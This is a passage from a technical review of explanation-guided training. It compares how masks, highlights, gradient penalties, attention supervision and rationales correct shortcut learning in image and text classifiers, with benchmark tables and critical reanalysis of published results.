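On digits, most of the methods that change the loss did nearly as well with half masks as with full ones. Friedrich and colleagues describe this as the general result, but on clothing three of the penalties fell 7 to 13 points short with half masks. Counterexamples lost most of their benefit on both collections, because each copy still contained half a square in the telltale shade. Someone who uses counterexamples therefore has to mark the whole shortcut. A copy of a film review that replaced "Steven" but kept "Seagal" would have the same problem.

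CDEP's accuracy on digits rose almost as much with arbitrary masks as with correct ones, so most of the gain from correct masks cannot have come from the content of the correction. If the benchmark had included only correct masks, readers would have attributed the gain to the feedback. Empty masks also raised CDEP's accuracy, by 3.5 and 6.0 points, but these gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

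The influence-function penalty failed in the opposite way. Models trained with it on arbitrary masks had an accuracy of about 21% on clothing, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. A user who marked the wrong area could therefore make a model far less accurate. Results varied enormously between runs, which suggests that training collapsed in only some of them.

On clothing, HINT gained 21 points when the masks covered half of each garment and nothing when they covered all of it. Friedrich and colleagues do not explain this odd result. The gain with half masks shows that a reward can remove this shortcut, so the failure with full masks does not mean that rewards fail in general.

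### How many corrections, and how late

In the main test, every training image came with a mask. Friedrich and colleagues also tried supplying masks for random subsets of the images, and a small fraction produced most of the improvement. The gradient penalty needed only a few dozen masks, while counterexamples needed considerably more. One likely reason is that developers can raise the weight of a penalty when masks are scarce. Sixty counterexamples added to 60,000 biased images make up only 0.1% of the training set, and each has the same weight as any other image.

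Developers often discover a shortcut only after training. Friedrich and colleagues simulated this by training for 50 passes through the data without corrections before switching each method on. They report that every method except CDEP and the influence-function penalty repaired the network. With the gradient penalty, accuracy dropped sharply before it recovered, probably because the penalty was initially much larger than the label loss.

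Training on the digits took 96 seconds without corrections, 178 with counterexamples, just under 300 with HINT or the Grad-CAM penalty, 492 with the gradient penalty, and 1,009 with the influence-function penalty.

All these accuracies are best cases, because Friedrich and colleagues chose the weight of each explanation loss that gave the highest accuracy on the test images. The chosen weights ranged from 0.1 to 1,000,000, and HINT's differed by a factor of 10,000 between digits and clothing. A developer facing a real shortcut may have no clean images for choosing the weight. The gradient penalty has a practical advantage here because it worked over the widest range of weights, and counterexamples have no weight to set.

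### Flat at the training images, steep between them

The gradient penalty also has a theoretical weakness, because a network could satisfy it and still use the square. The penalty makes the output flat only around each training image. The output could therefore depend on the shade like a staircase, with one flat step for each of the ten shades in the training data. The gradient would be zero at every training image, yet the shade would still determine the class. The results on digits and clothing show that the networks did not learn such a staircase, but the penalty does not rule it out.

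Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, analysed this problem for a flexible family of smooth functions. They proved that flat gradients at the training points keep the output steady elsewhere only if the function is very smooth overall. Smoothing the function that much can also stop the model from fitting the real evidence. In a small experiment with two features, one of them irrelevant, a network with a gradient penalty ignored the irrelevant feature near the training points but not further away. Adding a strong penalty on the size of all the parameters fixed this.

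Their alternative changes the marked inputs and asks the model to keep its answer:

$$L = \ell(f(x), y) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_i| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m),\, y\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the label loss, $m$ is the mask of irrelevant inputs, and $\epsilon$ contains the changes, each no larger than $\kappa$. The product $\epsilon \odot m$ restricts the changes to the marked inputs. Counterexamples change the marked pixels at random, while this loss uses the change that increases $\ell$ the most.

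That search gets harder as the number of marked inputs grows. Heo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a linear model trained on random changes. If $D$ irrelevant features copy the answer exactly and one relevant feature matches it with noise of variance $1/K$, the relevant feature gets a weight of $K/(K+D)$. When $K = 10$, that weight falls from 0.91 with one irrelevant feature to 0.10 with ninety. A gradient penalty acts on each marked input separately, so the two methods complement each other. Across one synthetic and three real datasets, combining them cut the error rate by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method.

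### Correcting with very little data

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested how well corrections work when clean images are scarce. Eight of its nine collections had 800 training and 200 validation images. In four of these, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of images. In the other four, 98% of one class had the same version of the shortcut, while the other class was evenly split. In all eight, each rare group, such as smiling faces without the usual watermark, had only eight training images.

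They compared five methods. Two come from research that does not use explanations: retraining the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, and group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Both need some images that break the pattern, so they could not have repaired a network trained only on Friedrich and colleagues' squares. Two others find the direction in which the shortcut varies inside the network. One removes that direction (projection), and the other penalises the gradient along it. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation, generates small changes to an image that flip the network's prediction. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its old label, much like a counterexample.

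The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut so that rare groups count equally.

| Task and shortcut | No correction | Last layer | Group DRO | Projection | Gradient penalty | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square, background | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smile, watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
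| Blond hair, gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour tint | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Stage of ovarian follicle, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Counterfactuals gave the best average accuracy in six of nine comparisons, including four versions with the shortcut spread differently. The follicle result is the most encouraging for practice because that shortcut occurred naturally and nobody strengthened it. But in a second version of the tissue task, counterfactuals left average accuracy at 75.4% and lowered accuracy on the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. Counterfactuals also required the most feedback. The program generated four altered images for each original, about 4,000 in most collections, and a second network trained on balanced data judged them in place of an expert.

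The other methods received the true group of each image, which developers rarely know. When Delzer and Bender estimated the groups by clustering the network's attribution maps, they found no usable groups in four of the nine collections. With estimated groups, the gradient penalty scored 68.8% on follicles, worse than no correction. Choosing settings was also unreliable because most validation sets had only two images in each rare group, so accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

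### A shortcut nobody planted

Schramowski and colleagues had no clean images for their study of plant disease. They cut discs from healthy sugar-beet leaves and from leaves infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot, and placed them on a nutrient gel. They photographed each disc on five consecutive days with a camera that records many wavelengths, including some beyond visible light. The collection has 2,410 images, 504 of which show healthy leaves. To keep a network from recognising individual discs, they put all the images of each disc in either the training or the test data.

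A network trained on the full spectrum reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes). This was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network identified infected leaves from the gel, even when spots were clearly visible. Measurements confirmed that gel under infected leaves reflected light differently.

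A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers applied this correction to every image using a mask of everything outside the leaf, and retrained the network with the Grad-CAM version of the gradient penalty. To test without the shortcut, they replaced the background of the test images with a uniform colour. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

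| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Full spectrum, unchanged | 99 | 95 |
| Full spectrum, background set to the average background | 81 | 87 |
| Full spectrum, background set to the average of whole images | 50 | 82 |
| Ordinary colour, unchanged | 89 | 87 |

With one of the two replacement backgrounds, the uncorrected network's accuracy fell to chance, while the corrected network's accuracy fell from 95% to 82%. This is good evidence that the correction changed what the network used, though the corrected network may still have relied partly on the gel. The artificial backgrounds may also have caused some of its drop, since neither network had seen anything like them in training.

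The correction did not fully work on ordinary colour images. Schramowski and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 1,000, but in some runs the network kept using the background. The corrected full-spectrum network relied mainly on wavelengths beyond visible light, which colour images lack. A penalty can remove a shortcut, but the network then needs other evidence good enough to replace it.

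The researchers had no clean images, so they chose the penalty weight by looking at the explanation maps. This avoids Friedrich and colleagues' reliance on test accuracy, but it favours whichever weight produces the most convincing maps. They also corrected a network that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photographs. The maps no longer highlighted the tag, but accuracy across five object classes fell from 78% to 73%.

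### Do explanations change people's trust?

Teso and Kersting had shown students recorded training sessions, and Schramowski and colleagues also ran a larger, redesigned version of that study. They recruited 106 people online and showed them 30 tiny black-and-white images with the predictions of a simulated model, whose accuracy rose in three stages from 50% to 100%. One group saw no explanations. Another saw explanations that soon settled on the two pixels in the true rule, and a third saw explanations that settled on a wrong pair. Everyone saw the same predictions, and as in the earlier study, nobody could correct the model.

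On a standard questionnaire about trust in automation, people who saw wrong explanations trusted the model significantly less than people who saw right explanations or none. Their belief that the model had learned the right rule did not rise significantly as its accuracy improved, whereas the other groups' belief did. Right explanations did not significantly increase overall trust compared with none. People seem to have assumed that an accurate model had learned the right rule until an explanation showed otherwise.

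## Do models trained on explanations do better on new data?

Most text collections contain shortcuts that nobody planted or listed, so researchers usually judge rationales by training one model on labels and another on labels plus rationales, then comparing their accuracy on new texts. Published results range from large gains to clear losses.

### What the surveys found

Hartmann and Sonntag tabulated methods that train language models on highlights or written explanations. The table lists each paper's task, model, type of explanation and training method. It also shows whether efficiency, out-of-domain accuracy or bias rose, fell or changed by less than 1% compared with a model trained without explanations. They concluded from this literature that explanations can help a model learn from fewer examples and raise accuracy in-domain and out-of-domain.

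They found almost no studies that compare methods with each other, and they name only two. Stacey and colleagues found that highlights and written explanations worked about equally well, and *Evaluating Explanations* compares attention supervision with a second training task. The table therefore shows that many methods have helped in some setting, but gives a developer little basis for choosing one.

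Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed a narrower group of studies, in which people correct a model after seeing its explanations. They started from well-known papers and followed citations in both directions. They then ran 16 keyword searches, kept every paper that ranked in the top 100 for at least two of them, and checked those 234 papers by hand.

Of the 15 selected studies, 13 include text classification, and 10 use naive Bayes, logistic regression or a support vector machine. Only two use pretrained language models (BERT and RoBERTa). Five use 20 Newsgroups, where names and punctuation habits often reveal the topic, and in three the researchers deliberately added wrong labels. Models trained on such data have more faults to correct than models trained on a typical dataset.

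Teso and colleagues conclude from Friedrich and colleagues' benchmark that no correction method does best on every test. They add that many recent studies simulate the user, and they call for standard benchmarks. Gao and colleagues (2022) surveyed explanation-guided learning, a broad term for using explanations to improve models. According to Gupta and Narayanan, that survey sorts methods by the type of explanation they use, which does not by itself show which methods generalise. Gupta and Narayanan instead sort the research by its aim, and find that most of it is meant to make models easier to interpret and a smaller part is meant to make them generalise better.

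### Why published gains can overstate the effect

Researchers have less reason to write up a method that changed nothing, so a table of published results probably leaves out some of these experiments. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) were more pessimistic about the literature than Hartmann and Sonntag. They write that significant gains in accuracy "have proven elusive", and that papers more often report better explanations, greater robustness or better results with few examples.

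Trying many versions of a method and reporting the best one also inflates the reported gain. Suppose a researcher tries 72 versions that all have no effect, and accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best version will beat the average by about 2.4 points by chance.

Carton and colleagues tried 72 versions of a model on two datasets and 36 on a third. The task in MultiRC is to judge whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct, and in FEVER it is to judge whether a Wikipedia passage supports a claim. e-SNLI contains the sentence pairs that Stacey and colleagues used. Each version combines two BERT networks, one that predicts which words people would mark and another that predicts the label from those words.

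The standard version treats all marked words alike and hides the rest. Carton and colleagues tried penalising the first network more heavily for missing a marked word, having it choose whole sentences, and tagging the important words instead of hiding the rest. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Collection | Ordinary BERT | Standard version | Best version | Versions tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
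| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 | 72 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 | 72 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 | 36 |

The standard version did worse than ordinary BERT on two of the three datasets. The best versions did better on all three, though the gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant.

The gain on MultiRC is probably not all luck. Carton and colleagues estimated that, on average across all 72 versions, the heavier penalty added 1.7 points, whole sentences 1.5 and tags 1.2. Adding these to the standard version's 67.0% gives 71.4%, close to the best version's result. The same changes helped less on FEVER, and on e-SNLI the tags lowered accuracy by a point. All these tests used texts from the same collections as the training data, so they measure only in-domain accuracy.

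### Larger gains with fewer labels

*Evaluating Explanations* shows more clearly how the benefit depends on the amount of data. It trained BERT on 600, 900 or 1,200 of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated. One version added attention supervision. Another had to predict the highlighted words as well as the label, and shared most of its parameters between the two tasks. Neither version received highlights at test time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

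| Training method | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Second task | 75.2 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Attention supervision | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 |

Attention supervision added 6.0 points with 600 reviews but only 2.9 with 1,200. The second task did not help with 600 reviews and added 1.4 points with 1,200. Kamp and colleagues suggest its effect was weaker because the network may not learn enough about the highlights, or because what it learns may not reach the part that predicts the label.

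A network trained on 600 highlighted reviews did slightly better than one trained on 1,200 reviews with labels alone. Since highlighting roughly doubles the annotation time, the two sets would have taken about the same work to annotate. Highlights would save labour mainly where reviews are scarce.

### Tests on text from other sources

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) set out to measure out-of-domain accuracy systematically. They trained BigBird, a relative of BERT that can process longer texts, on short film reviews from the SST collection and on e-SNLI. They obtained the model's word scores in three ways: input times gradient, attention in the last layer, and a separately trained component that predicts the scores. They combined each way with six measures of distance from the human highlights, for a total of 18 methods, and ran the training three times with each method.

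The table shows some of the results in percent, as accuracy for reviews and macro F1 for sentence pairs. Absolute error adds up the absolute differences between the model's scores and the highlights. The ranking loss requires only that every marked word score higher than every unmarked one.

| Training | SST, in-domain | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI, in-domain | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
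| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradients, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Gradients, ranking | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Learned scores, absolute error | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |
| Learned scores, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

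On SST, all 18 methods scored within about a point of each other, but on the long film reviews they ranged from 74.7% to 96.7%. A developer who looked only at in-domain accuracy could not have told which methods generalise well and which greatly reduce accuracy on new data. The best method also depended on the task. Ranking scored highest on MNLI, but on all three new sources of reviews it did worse than training on labels alone.

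Joshi and colleagues report that many of the out-of-domain gains are statistically significant. Their figures make this doubtful for reviews, because the accuracy of the model trained on labels alone varied so much between runs. On the long film reviews, its standard deviation over the three runs was 6.8 points. For gradients with absolute error, applying the test they name (Welch's t-test) to the published means and deviations gives a p-value above 0.1 for each of the three new sources, compared with the usual threshold of 0.05. The gain from ranking on MNLI has stronger support, with a p-value of about 0.03, but it is the best of 18 results.

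The model that improved on MNLI was also weak to begin with. Trained on labels alone, BigBird had a macro F1 of 76.2% on e-SNLI, whereas the ordinary BERT in Kamp and colleagues' experiments had an F1 of 89.4%. Highlights may have made up for training that was poor in other respects. When Stacey and colleagues started from a stronger BERT, supervision raised its accuracy on MNLI by less than a percentage point.

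A second kind of test used contrast sets, which add slightly edited copies of the test examples. Joshi and colleagues counted an example as correct only if the model got the original and all its edited copies right. On film reviews, this score rose from 73.9% to 81.5% with gradients and absolute error. On sentence pairs, it rose only from 16.8% to 17.5%. The third kind used short artificial texts to check single skills, such as handling typing errors. Training on gradients usually reduced failures on these texts, training on attention had mixed effects, and training on learned scores increased failures.

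### How much detail the highlights need

In the same study, a general list of sentiment words worked about as well as highlights for each review. With gradients and absolute error, the two gave the same accuracy on Amazon reviews (92.0%) and differed by half a point or less on Yelp and the long film reviews. Much of the benefit may therefore come from general knowledge of which words express praise or complaint, and this knowledge doesn't require marking each review. The lists did worse on the artificial texts, where only one of the six methods trained with lists had fewer failures than training on labels alone.

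Joshi and colleagues also tried using highlights for only part of the training set. On the long film reviews, they obtained 96.5% with highlights for the 5% of reviews in which the model's top word scores were lowest, and 95.5% with highlights for every review. Highlights for a random 5% of reviews gave 92.4%, but highlights for a random 15% gave 86.2%, below the 89.8% obtained with none. If the content of the highlights caused the gains, tripling their number should not eliminate them, which suggests that many of these differences are chance variation between runs.

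Another experiment compared different uses of the same amount of annotation time, starting from 1,000 labelled reviews. On average, half an hour of highlighting improved results about as much as 24 hours of labelling new reviews. At the measured speeds, 16 highlighted reviews matched 615 new labels, which is hard to believe as a general rule. The comparison favours highlighting because the new labels came from different annotators than the original ones, and small numbers of them made the model slightly worse. After 48 hours, new labels helped more than highlights. The score on the film review contrast set rose from 71.8% to 73.4% with highlights, 77.1% with new labels and 78.7% with new reviews that were both labelled and highlighted.

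### Fourteen tasks and four models

In 2025 Kamp and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, applying the same attention supervision to four models on 14 versions of six text collections. The models, which have 110 to 160 million parameters, were BERT, its newer relative ModernBERT, and Pythia and GPT-Neo, which process text only from left to right. They trained each model three times on each task, with and without supervision, and divided the F1 score with supervision by the score without it.

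The average effect was positive on six of the 14 tasks for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo. The paper reports consistent improvement across runs in only ten of the 56 combinations of model and task, five of them with BERT. Its confidence intervals also show consistent harm in six. These intervals are rough because each is based on three runs. The table shows the F1 score without supervision and the relative change with supervision.

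| Task | BERT | Pythia | ModernBERT | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, same topics | 0.808, +1% | 0.741, −7% | 0.733, +1% | 0.677, −1% |
| Arguments, new topics | 0.692, +14% | 0.712, −7% | 0.702, −3% | 0.674, −3% |
| Film reviews | 0.898, 0% | 0.864, 0% | 0.748, +3% | 0.676, 0% |
| Hate speech, all highlights | 0.660, +1% | 0.582, +7% | 0.499, +22% | 0.542, +2% |
| Hate speech, shared highlights | 0.673, −1% | 0.621, +3% | 0.547, +14% | 0.541, +2% |
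| Language inference | 0.894, 0% | 0.860, 0% | 0.807, −2% | 0.706, −1% |

BERT's result on arguments is the best evidence here that highlights can help a model generalise. Without supervision, BERT scored 12 points lower on new topics than on familiar ones, and supervision reduced this gap to about 3 points. A model that recognises arguments by words from the minimum wage debate can make little use of those words on another topic, so highlights of the argument itself could plausibly help. But the other three models did worse on new topics with the same highlights.

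In the other eight tasks, the model decides whether a sentence contains a certain kind of phrase or name, such as a person's name. When it does, the highlighted words are the complete reason for the label. Even with these complete rationales, the average effect stayed between −5% and +5%. BERT, at least, had little to learn from the rationales, since it scored between 0.84 and 0.97 without them.

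Kamp and colleagues varied the highlights only for the hate speech task, using either every word that any annotator had marked or only the words that all of them had marked. Using every marked word gave the larger relative gain in three of the four models, and they conclude that words the annotators disagree about carry useful information.

The final scores do not support this conclusion. A model trained on labels alone never sees the highlights, so its score should be the same whether they are pooled or shared, but by chance ModernBERT scored 0.499 in one case and 0.547 in the other. Applying the relative gain to each score gives ModernBERT a final score of about 0.61 with pooled highlights and 0.62 with shared ones. Pythia's final scores were about 0.62 and 0.64, and the other two models did equally well with both. Pooling looked better mainly because its labels-only baselines happened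 to score lower.

### When can an explanation help?

Hartmann and Sonntag describe a formal answer that Hase and Bansal (2021) reached through experiments on artificial data. In this account, some hidden information connects a text to its label, and an explanation can improve a model if the model infers this information better from the text and explanation together than from the text alone.

In "Spielberg made it moving", a highlight on "moving" supplies the hidden information about which word expresses praise. The highlight adds much less if the model has already learned from other reviews, or from earlier training on other texts, that "moving" is praise. This would explain why the gains in *Evaluating Explanations* shrank as the number of reviews grew, and why attention supervision did so little for DeBERTa, the strongest model that Stacey and colleagues tried.

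Hartmann and Sonntag report a common assumption that written explanations suit complex reasoning tasks better than highlights do, but say this assumption still needs a more formal basis. Kamp and colleagues, however, cite Hase and Bansal's finding that highlights helped more than written explanations on one retrieval task.

Developers would like to know in advance whether a set of highlights will be useful. A natural candidate is sufficiency, which measures whether the highlighted words alone support the label. Kamp and colleagues define it as

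$$\text{suff}(x) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $x$ is the full text and $r$ is the text with every unmarked word removed. The toy classifier gives "Spielberg made it moving" a probability of 0.92 and "moving" alone 0.62, so the sufficiency is 0.30. A value near or below zero means that the highlight supports the label at least about as strongly as the full text does. Kamp and colleagues expected such highlights to be the most useful for training.

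Sufficiency predicted the gains from supervision poorly. Across the six collections, BERT tended to gain more where sufficiency was lower, but the correlation of −0.49 was far from statistically significant, and the other models showed weak correlations or none. Individual texts often showed the opposite pattern. In the tasks where supervision had helped BERT and GPT-Neo most, the supervised models were right far more often on the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency than on the tenth with the lowest.

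The formula is part of the reason. Neither probability can be negative, so sufficiency can exceed 0.5 only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text. With two possible labels, the model then gets that text right. Similarly, a value below −0.5 means the model gets the text wrong. Kamp and colleagues observed both thresholds for BERT on arguments. Sufficiency therefore depends on both the quality of the highlight and the model's success on the full text. Kamp and colleagues conclude that it measures the influence of the unmarked words and rename it "contextual impact".

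Carton and colleagues had tried a simpler version of the idea, measuring how accurately BERT labels texts reduced to their highlights. An ordinary BERT scored 74% on reduced MultiRC passages and 68% on the full ones. On FEVER the two scores were about equal, and on e-SNLI it did worse on the reduced texts. The gains from training on the highlights followed roughly the same order across the three datasets.

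However, this test can give misleading results. A text with most of its words removed is unlike anything in the training data, so an ordinary model may misclassify it. Training the model on reduced texts as well avoids this problem, but the model may then predict the label from the pattern of highlights. On e-SNLI, such training raised accuracy to nearly 100%, probably because annotators had followed different instructions for each label and so highlighted words in different patterns.

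Carton and colleagues also found that leaving out marked words hurts results more than including irrelevant ones. On MultiRC, passages cut down to their marked words gave better results than full passages until about 40% of the marked words were also removed. Adding as many irrelevant words as there were marked words did much less harm. The model mislabelled about a quarter of the passages when it saw only the marked words, but it would have labelled 27% of those correctly from the full text.

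Carton and colleagues tried leaving misleading highlights out of training. Across the versions they trained, this had no clear effect on MultiRC and lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points on FEVER and 3.2 on e-SNLI. They suggest that the loss of training data may have outweighed the improvement in its quality.

### Larger language models

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, worked with much larger models and used explanations written by a language model rather than people. They collected 34 Chinese datasets for tasks such as detecting an author's stance or sorting texts by topic. They gave each training example and its correct label to Hunyuan-turbo, a commercial language model, which wrote the reasoning in prose. People checked doubtful labels and revised some of the 252,507 explanations. The researchers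 then trained Qwen1.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters, about 290 times as many as BERT.

The obvious ways to use an explanation are to make the model write it before the label or after it, or to mix separate examples of the two. All three did worse on average than training on labels alone. One problem is that language models usually learn from the average loss over all tokens. If a label has 2 tokens and its explanation has 98, the label makes up only 2% of that average. A method that Shi and colleagues call Align averages the two losses separately and then adds them:

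$$L = \frac{1}{T_y}\sum_{t=1}^{T_y} \ell_t^{\,y} + \frac{1}{T_r}\sum_{t=1}^{T_r} \ell_t^{\,r}$$

Here $T_y$ and $T_r$ are the numbers of tokens in the labels and the explanations, and $\ell_t$ is the loss on one token. The table gives average scores in percent over five types of task, by number of parameters. Only the models in the explanations-first row wrote an explanation before answering.

| Training | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
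|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 62.9 | 78.4 |
| Labels only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Explanation first, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label first, then explanation | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Separate examples, mixed | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Align | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Align added 3.6 points to the smallest model but at most 0.4 to the two larger ones. Shi and colleagues also examined cases in which the 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly when asked directly but incorrectly after writing out its reasoning. Most of these errors came from misreading part of the text, and few from faulty logic. Stance often depends on one key phrase, and a model that comments on the whole text has more chances to misread something.

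The explanations helped more with new types of task. Shi and colleagues left each of four task types out of training in turn, then tested the model on the missing type. Compared with training on labels alone, Align raised the average score by about 8 points for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 4 points for the 1.8 billion model and 1 point for the 7 billion model. Each figure comes from a single training run.

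These gains do not show what human corrections would do. A stronger model wrote the explanations, so part of the benefit may be knowledge it passed on to weaker models. Kamp and colleagues cite two other studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which explanations improved larger models such as Mistral-7B. Those explanations were also machine-made, generated by attribution methods, and the researchers put them in the prompt.

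## Does a corrected model rely on the evidence people marked?

A model trained on highlights can do better on new texts without relying more on the highlighted words. Many studies measure only the kind of explanation they corrected during training, and Friedrich and colleagues' image benchmark showed that a correction method tends to look best on that kind.

### Matching the highlights without using them

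Suppose a network has two attention layers and someone has highlighted "moving" in "Spielberg made it moving". In the first layer, the position of "moving" gives 0.8 of its attention to "Spielberg" and 0.2 to itself, so it now carries information about the name. In the second, the summary token gives all its attention to the position of "moving". This matches the highlight exactly, but the prediction may still depend on the name.

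Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, call measures that look at one layer local and measures that trace information through the whole network global. A simple global measure is attention rollout, which multiplies the layers together:

$$R = \tilde{A}_L \cdots \tilde{A}_2 \tilde{A}_1, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Row $i$ of the matrix $A_l$ contains the attention weights of position $i$ in layer $l$. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the information each position keeps from the layer below. In the example, if the summary token attends only to itself in the first layer, rollout makes the name visible again, giving 0.3 to "moving", 0.2 to "Spielberg" and 0.5 to the summary token.

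Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains the predictions of ordinary models, and Ferreira and colleagues describe the evidence as conflicting. Supervised attention needs a separate check either way, because the model was trained to make its attention match the highlights.

### Six measures of the same models

Ferreira and colleagues trained BigBird, the model that Joshi and colleagues had used, on 6,920 short film reviews from SST. They repeated each kind of training 15 times with different random seeds. Supervised training used one of three measures, which were top-layer attention, rollout and input times gradient. They also explained every model with ALTI and two versions of DecompX, which were not used in training. These global measures track how each word's representation contributes to the next layer, and one version of DecompX includes the final classification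 layer. In tests that kept or deleted the highest-scoring words, ALTI and DecompX were the most faithful measures.

The first table shows how well each measure agreed with the highlights on held-out SST reviews. The score is the percentage chance that a marked word gets a higher attribution than an unmarked one, so random attributions would score 50. The last three rows come from a stricter kind of training.

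| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Attention supervised | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Rollout supervised | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Gradients supervised | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
| Attention, strict | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
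| Rollout, strict | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Gradients, strict | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

Supervising attention raised the attention score from 35.6 to 78.6, while the score from DecompX with the final layer went from 58.5 to 58.4. Only the ALTI results suggest that the model relied somewhat more on the marked words. In a layer-by-layer analysis, attributions had changed almost only in the top layer, much as in the two-layer example. Supervising rollout or gradients in the ordinary way barely changed even the supervised measure.

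The second table gives macro F1 in percent. SST is in-domain, and the other four test sets come from other sources.

| Training | SST | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention supervised | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout supervised | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Gradients supervised | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
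| Attention, strict | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, strict | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Gradients, strict | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

Supervising attention raised the average over the four out-of-domain sets from 90.1 to 91.0, partly because there were fewer bad runs. On the long film reviews, the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. In Welch's t-tests on the published means and standard deviations, only the gain on Yelp is significant at the 0.05 level. However, Kamp and colleagues found that supervision did not reliably make models trained with different seeds agree on individual texts.

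Over the 15 runs, supervising gradients raised F1 on Yelp by only 0.3 points, whereas Joshi and colleagues had found a 2.5-point gain in accuracy over three runs with the same pretrained model.

### Forcing the whole network to match

Ordinary training had left the rollout loss at 0.064, twice the 0.032 that a network reached when it trained on that loss alone. The researchers had chosen the weight $\lambda$ by the loss on labels, which favours models that give up little accuracy to match the highlights. To see what a closer match would do, Ferreira and colleagues turned the explanation loss into a limit:

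$$\min_\theta L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{exp}}(\theta) \le b$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The researchers set the bound $b$ close to the lowest explanation loss they could reach, and the training program automatically adjusted $\lambda$ to enforce it.

Under this limit, supervising attention still changed little besides the attention and ALTI scores. Supervising rollout raised every measure, and DecompX without the final layer rose from 57.5 to 81.3. The network seemed to rely much more on the marked words, but its F1 fell on all five test sets, by 3.3 points on SST and by an average of about 2 points on the other four. Strict supervision of gradients lowered F1 far more.

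Supervised attention brought a small gain, with little sign that the model relied more on the marked words. Strictly supervised rollout made the model rely on them more but lowered its accuracy. Neither result fits the usual account of these methods, in which highlights make a model rely on better evidence and this helps it on new data. Across individual runs, too, a closer match with the highlights did not predict better results on new data.

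The experiment does not show that relying on good evidence is harmful. The rollout target weights all marked words equally, and a network forced to follow it may be less able to combine words such as "hardly moving". The highlights are also imperfect, because a program derived them from sentiment labels that people gave to phrases. Ferreira and colleagues tested only one task and one pretrained model. They expect similar results on other tasks but have not shown them.

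### Gains from meaningless marks

If a model improves because of what people marked, meaningless marks should not help it. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this with two methods for training models that answer questions about images. HINT is a ranking method from Selvaraju and colleagues. SCR, a related method, penalises a model when an irrelevant region influences the correct answer more than a relevant one does.

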